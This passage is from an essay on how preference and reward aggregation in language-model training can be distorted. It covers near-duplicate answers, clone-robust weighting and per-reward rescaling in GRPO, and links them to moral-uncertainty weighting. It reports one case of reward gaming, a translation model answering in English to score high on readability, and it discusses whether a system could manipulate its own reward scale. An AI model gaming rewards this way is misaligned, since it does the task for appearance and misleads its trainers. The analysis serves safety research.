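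One example is a system that guesses people's favourite pets. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each have a one-half chance of being chosen. Adding "feline" as a third option should split the cat lovers between two words and leave "dog" at one half, but the usual model gives each word one third.

Fitting that model to real choices can reverse a majority preference, because similar answers split their support, as similar options do under My Favourite Option. If every list contains two answers of a kind that 60% of people prefer and one of a kind that 40% prefer, and the majority splits evenly, each of the majority's answers is chosen 30% of the time. The minority's answer is chosen 40% of the time, so its fitted score is higher by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29.

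Xu and colleagues found the same effect with real language models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate people choosing between the answers. The simulated people chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether they chose from two answers or four. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, probably because the three GPT-4 answers split the 70% and got only about 23% each, while the GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

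The scores can therefore depend on how often the model that writes the answers already produces each kind, because popular answers compete with each other more when the model produces more of them. Suppose it produces the popular kind 80% of the time. For lists of four answers, a formula from Xu and colleagues implies that the trained system will end up producing the less popular kind if fewer than about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

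This failure doesn't occur with pairs, the usual format, but pairs don't protect every training method. Inclusive learning, for example, aims to make a chatbot's answers reflect the range of people's preferences. Suppose there are 10 ways to express an idea that 60% of people prefer, and n ways to express an idea that the other 40% prefer. With unlimited data, the chatbot expresses the first idea with probability 15/(15 + n). This is 60% when n is 10, as intended, but only 13% when n is 100. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

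### Weighting answers by their uniqueness

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a remedy for duplicates in pairwise comparisons. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer on the list. When fitting the reward model, they multiply each comparison by the weights of both answers.

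They illustrate the weights with a square with sides of length 1. With answers at three of the corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer 0.1 away from the third corner lowers the first two weights to about 0.34 and 0.24 and the third to 0.025. The new answer gets about 0.395.

This resembles MacAskill and colleagues' proposal to divide an option's weight among its versions, but the weights here cover all possible answers. A duplicate therefore takes its weight mainly from the original, even if the duplicate wasn't available before. That answers part of Gustafsson's objection about the agent who receives a second pen. Measuring the distance between answers also tests whether they are near-copies, although somebody has to choose the measure.

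Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to near-duplicates and that the usual method isn't. Under the weighted method, for any chosen tolerance, a new answer that is similar enough to an existing one can't change any existing answer's score by more than that tolerance. They assume that there is enough data to show the true proportion of people who prefer each answer in every pair, and that each person's valuations change only gradually as answers become less similar.

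The guarantee covers adding one sufficiently close answer. In the square, adding the answer 0.1 away raised the combined weight near the third corner from 0.375 to 0.42. Someone who wanted more weight there could add a series of answers, each slightly further from the original than the last.

The requirement of gradual change also excludes the typing-error example, in which everyone rejected the faulty copy however small the error. If the short answer has weight 1/2 and the two detailed ones 1/4 each, the clean detailed answer still wins by 0.575 to 0.55, counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie. Under the theorem's assumptions, people would choose almost at random between two nearly identical copies, and the short answer would win.

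In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate people with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. The usual method gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted method gave roughly the same scores with and without them. The researchers designed the test to show the problem and don't claim to know how common near-duplicates are in practice. In real datasets, an answer may appear in only one comparison, which is far less data than the theorem requires.

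### Rescaling rewards over sampled answers

Some training methods compute a scale from answers the model has just produced. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program scores them. To calculate each answer's advantage, the program subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

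When there are several rewards, for example for accuracy and brevity, developers can add them up before or after rescaling. Let rᵢ(A) be answer A's score on reward i, and let S(A) be the sum of its scores. The two possibilities are

- rescaling the sum: [S(A) − mean of S] / (standard deviation of S)
- rescaling each reward: Σᵢ [rᵢ(A) − mean of rᵢ] / (standard deviation of rᵢ).

The second formula ranks answers by narrow variance normalisation. It uses the group of sampled answers as the reference set and equal weights instead of credences.

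Rescaling the sum gives more influence to rewards with larger variances. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the correlation between each reward and the advantage. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Rescaling each reward separately makes both correlations about 0.71.

They compared the methods on translating English sentences into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With Meta's Llama model, rescaling the sum raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. Rescaling each reward separately gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred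 these translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% when the sum was rescaled. Separate rescaling also did better with the two other models they tested for Japanese.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to rescale each reward separately. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first answer earns nothing, rescaling the sum gives advantages of about −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. Separate rescaling gives advantages twice as large if the second answer earns both rewards instead of one. However, like any narrow method applied to two options, it still discards the size of the gap on each reward.

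After rescaling each reward, their method also rescales the total advantages across a whole batch of questions. This doesn't affect the balance between rewards within a group. The table shows some of their results.

| Test | Measure | Sum rescaled | Each reward rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
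| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Answers over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AMC maths, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Apps coding, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Tests passed | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Apps coding, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Programs with bugs | 20.3% | 18.8% |

Separate rescaling usually did better, but not on every measure. On the AIME problems, the small DeepSeek model scored 29.8% before training, so separate rescaling mainly kept accuracy from falling while making answers much shorter.

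Giving the rewards equal variance didn't give them equal influence over what the models learned. In the maths tests, staying within the length limit was much easier than finding the right answer, and under both methods the small DeepSeek model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward to three quarters or half of its original value for a larger model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy on AIME with separate rescaling rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

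Other developers have adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for generating images, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

### A group with one outlier

Separate rescaling should also have the weakness of narrow variance normalisation. Suppose a model writes four answers, and the training program scores them for accuracy and brevity.

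| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Advantage if D's accuracy is 9 | Advantage if D's accuracy is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 1.75 | 1.18 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| C | 8 | 6 | −0.41 | 1.28 |
| D | 9 or 1 | 2 | −1.67 | −3.36 |

If D's accuracy is 9, the standard deviation of accuracy is about 0.71. A has the highest advantage, and training makes C less likely. If D's accuracy is 1, the standard deviation rises to about 3.54, so differences in accuracy between A, B and C count for only a fifth as much, while differences in brevity count for as much as before. C then moves ahead of A, even though the scores of A, B and C haven't changed and D is last in both cases.

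Rescaling the sum avoids this reversal. The sums for A, B and C are 15, 14 and 14 whatever D scores, and dividing them all by the same number doesn't change their order. But the order still depends on the units, and multiplying every brevity score by ten would put C ahead of A by 68 to 60. Developers who combine rewards therefore face the same choice as the morally uncertain agent, between fixing an exchange rate and letting it depend on the list of options.

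The size of the effect depends on the rewards. In the maths tests, each reward was either 0 or 1, so no answer could score far below the others. The accuracy reward for using software tools ran from −3 to 3, which allows larger outliers. Training also averages over many groups, so a single group has only a small effect. Outliers would change what a model learned only if they were common and more extreme on one reward than on the others. The published comparisons tested whole training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of outliers.

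### The gap between these systems and moral manipulation

None of this shows that a system in use manipulates its own moral weights. The rewards in the group-based experiments measured qualities such as accuracy, length and readability, and their weights didn't represent credence in moral theories. The rescaling also happens during training. A trained chatbot doesn't need to calculate advantages over a group of answers when it responds to a user, so it has no such scale to manipulate.

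Group-based training also discourages many of the answers that would distort the scale. It scores every answer the model samples, whereas a penalty on actions covers only those the system carries out. D's advantage of −3.36 makes the model less likely to produce similar answers.

This protection is weaker if the outlier is unusually good on one reward. If D's accuracy were 17 instead of 1, the standard deviation of accuracy would be the same and C would still beat A, but D's advantage would be about 0.03, so training would do almost nothing to discourage D.

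A model's answers can influence its own reward model, which is closer to the concern about systems that generate their own options. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a model that often produced popular answers could cause the reward model to favour unpopular ones, because similar answers shared their support. The model didn't need to represent the reward calculation or choose its answers to affect it.

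To look for deliberate manipulation, researchers would need to test a real system that aggregates moral theories and proposes its own options, using the test suggested for the shutdown system, which includes a switch to a fixed exchange rate.
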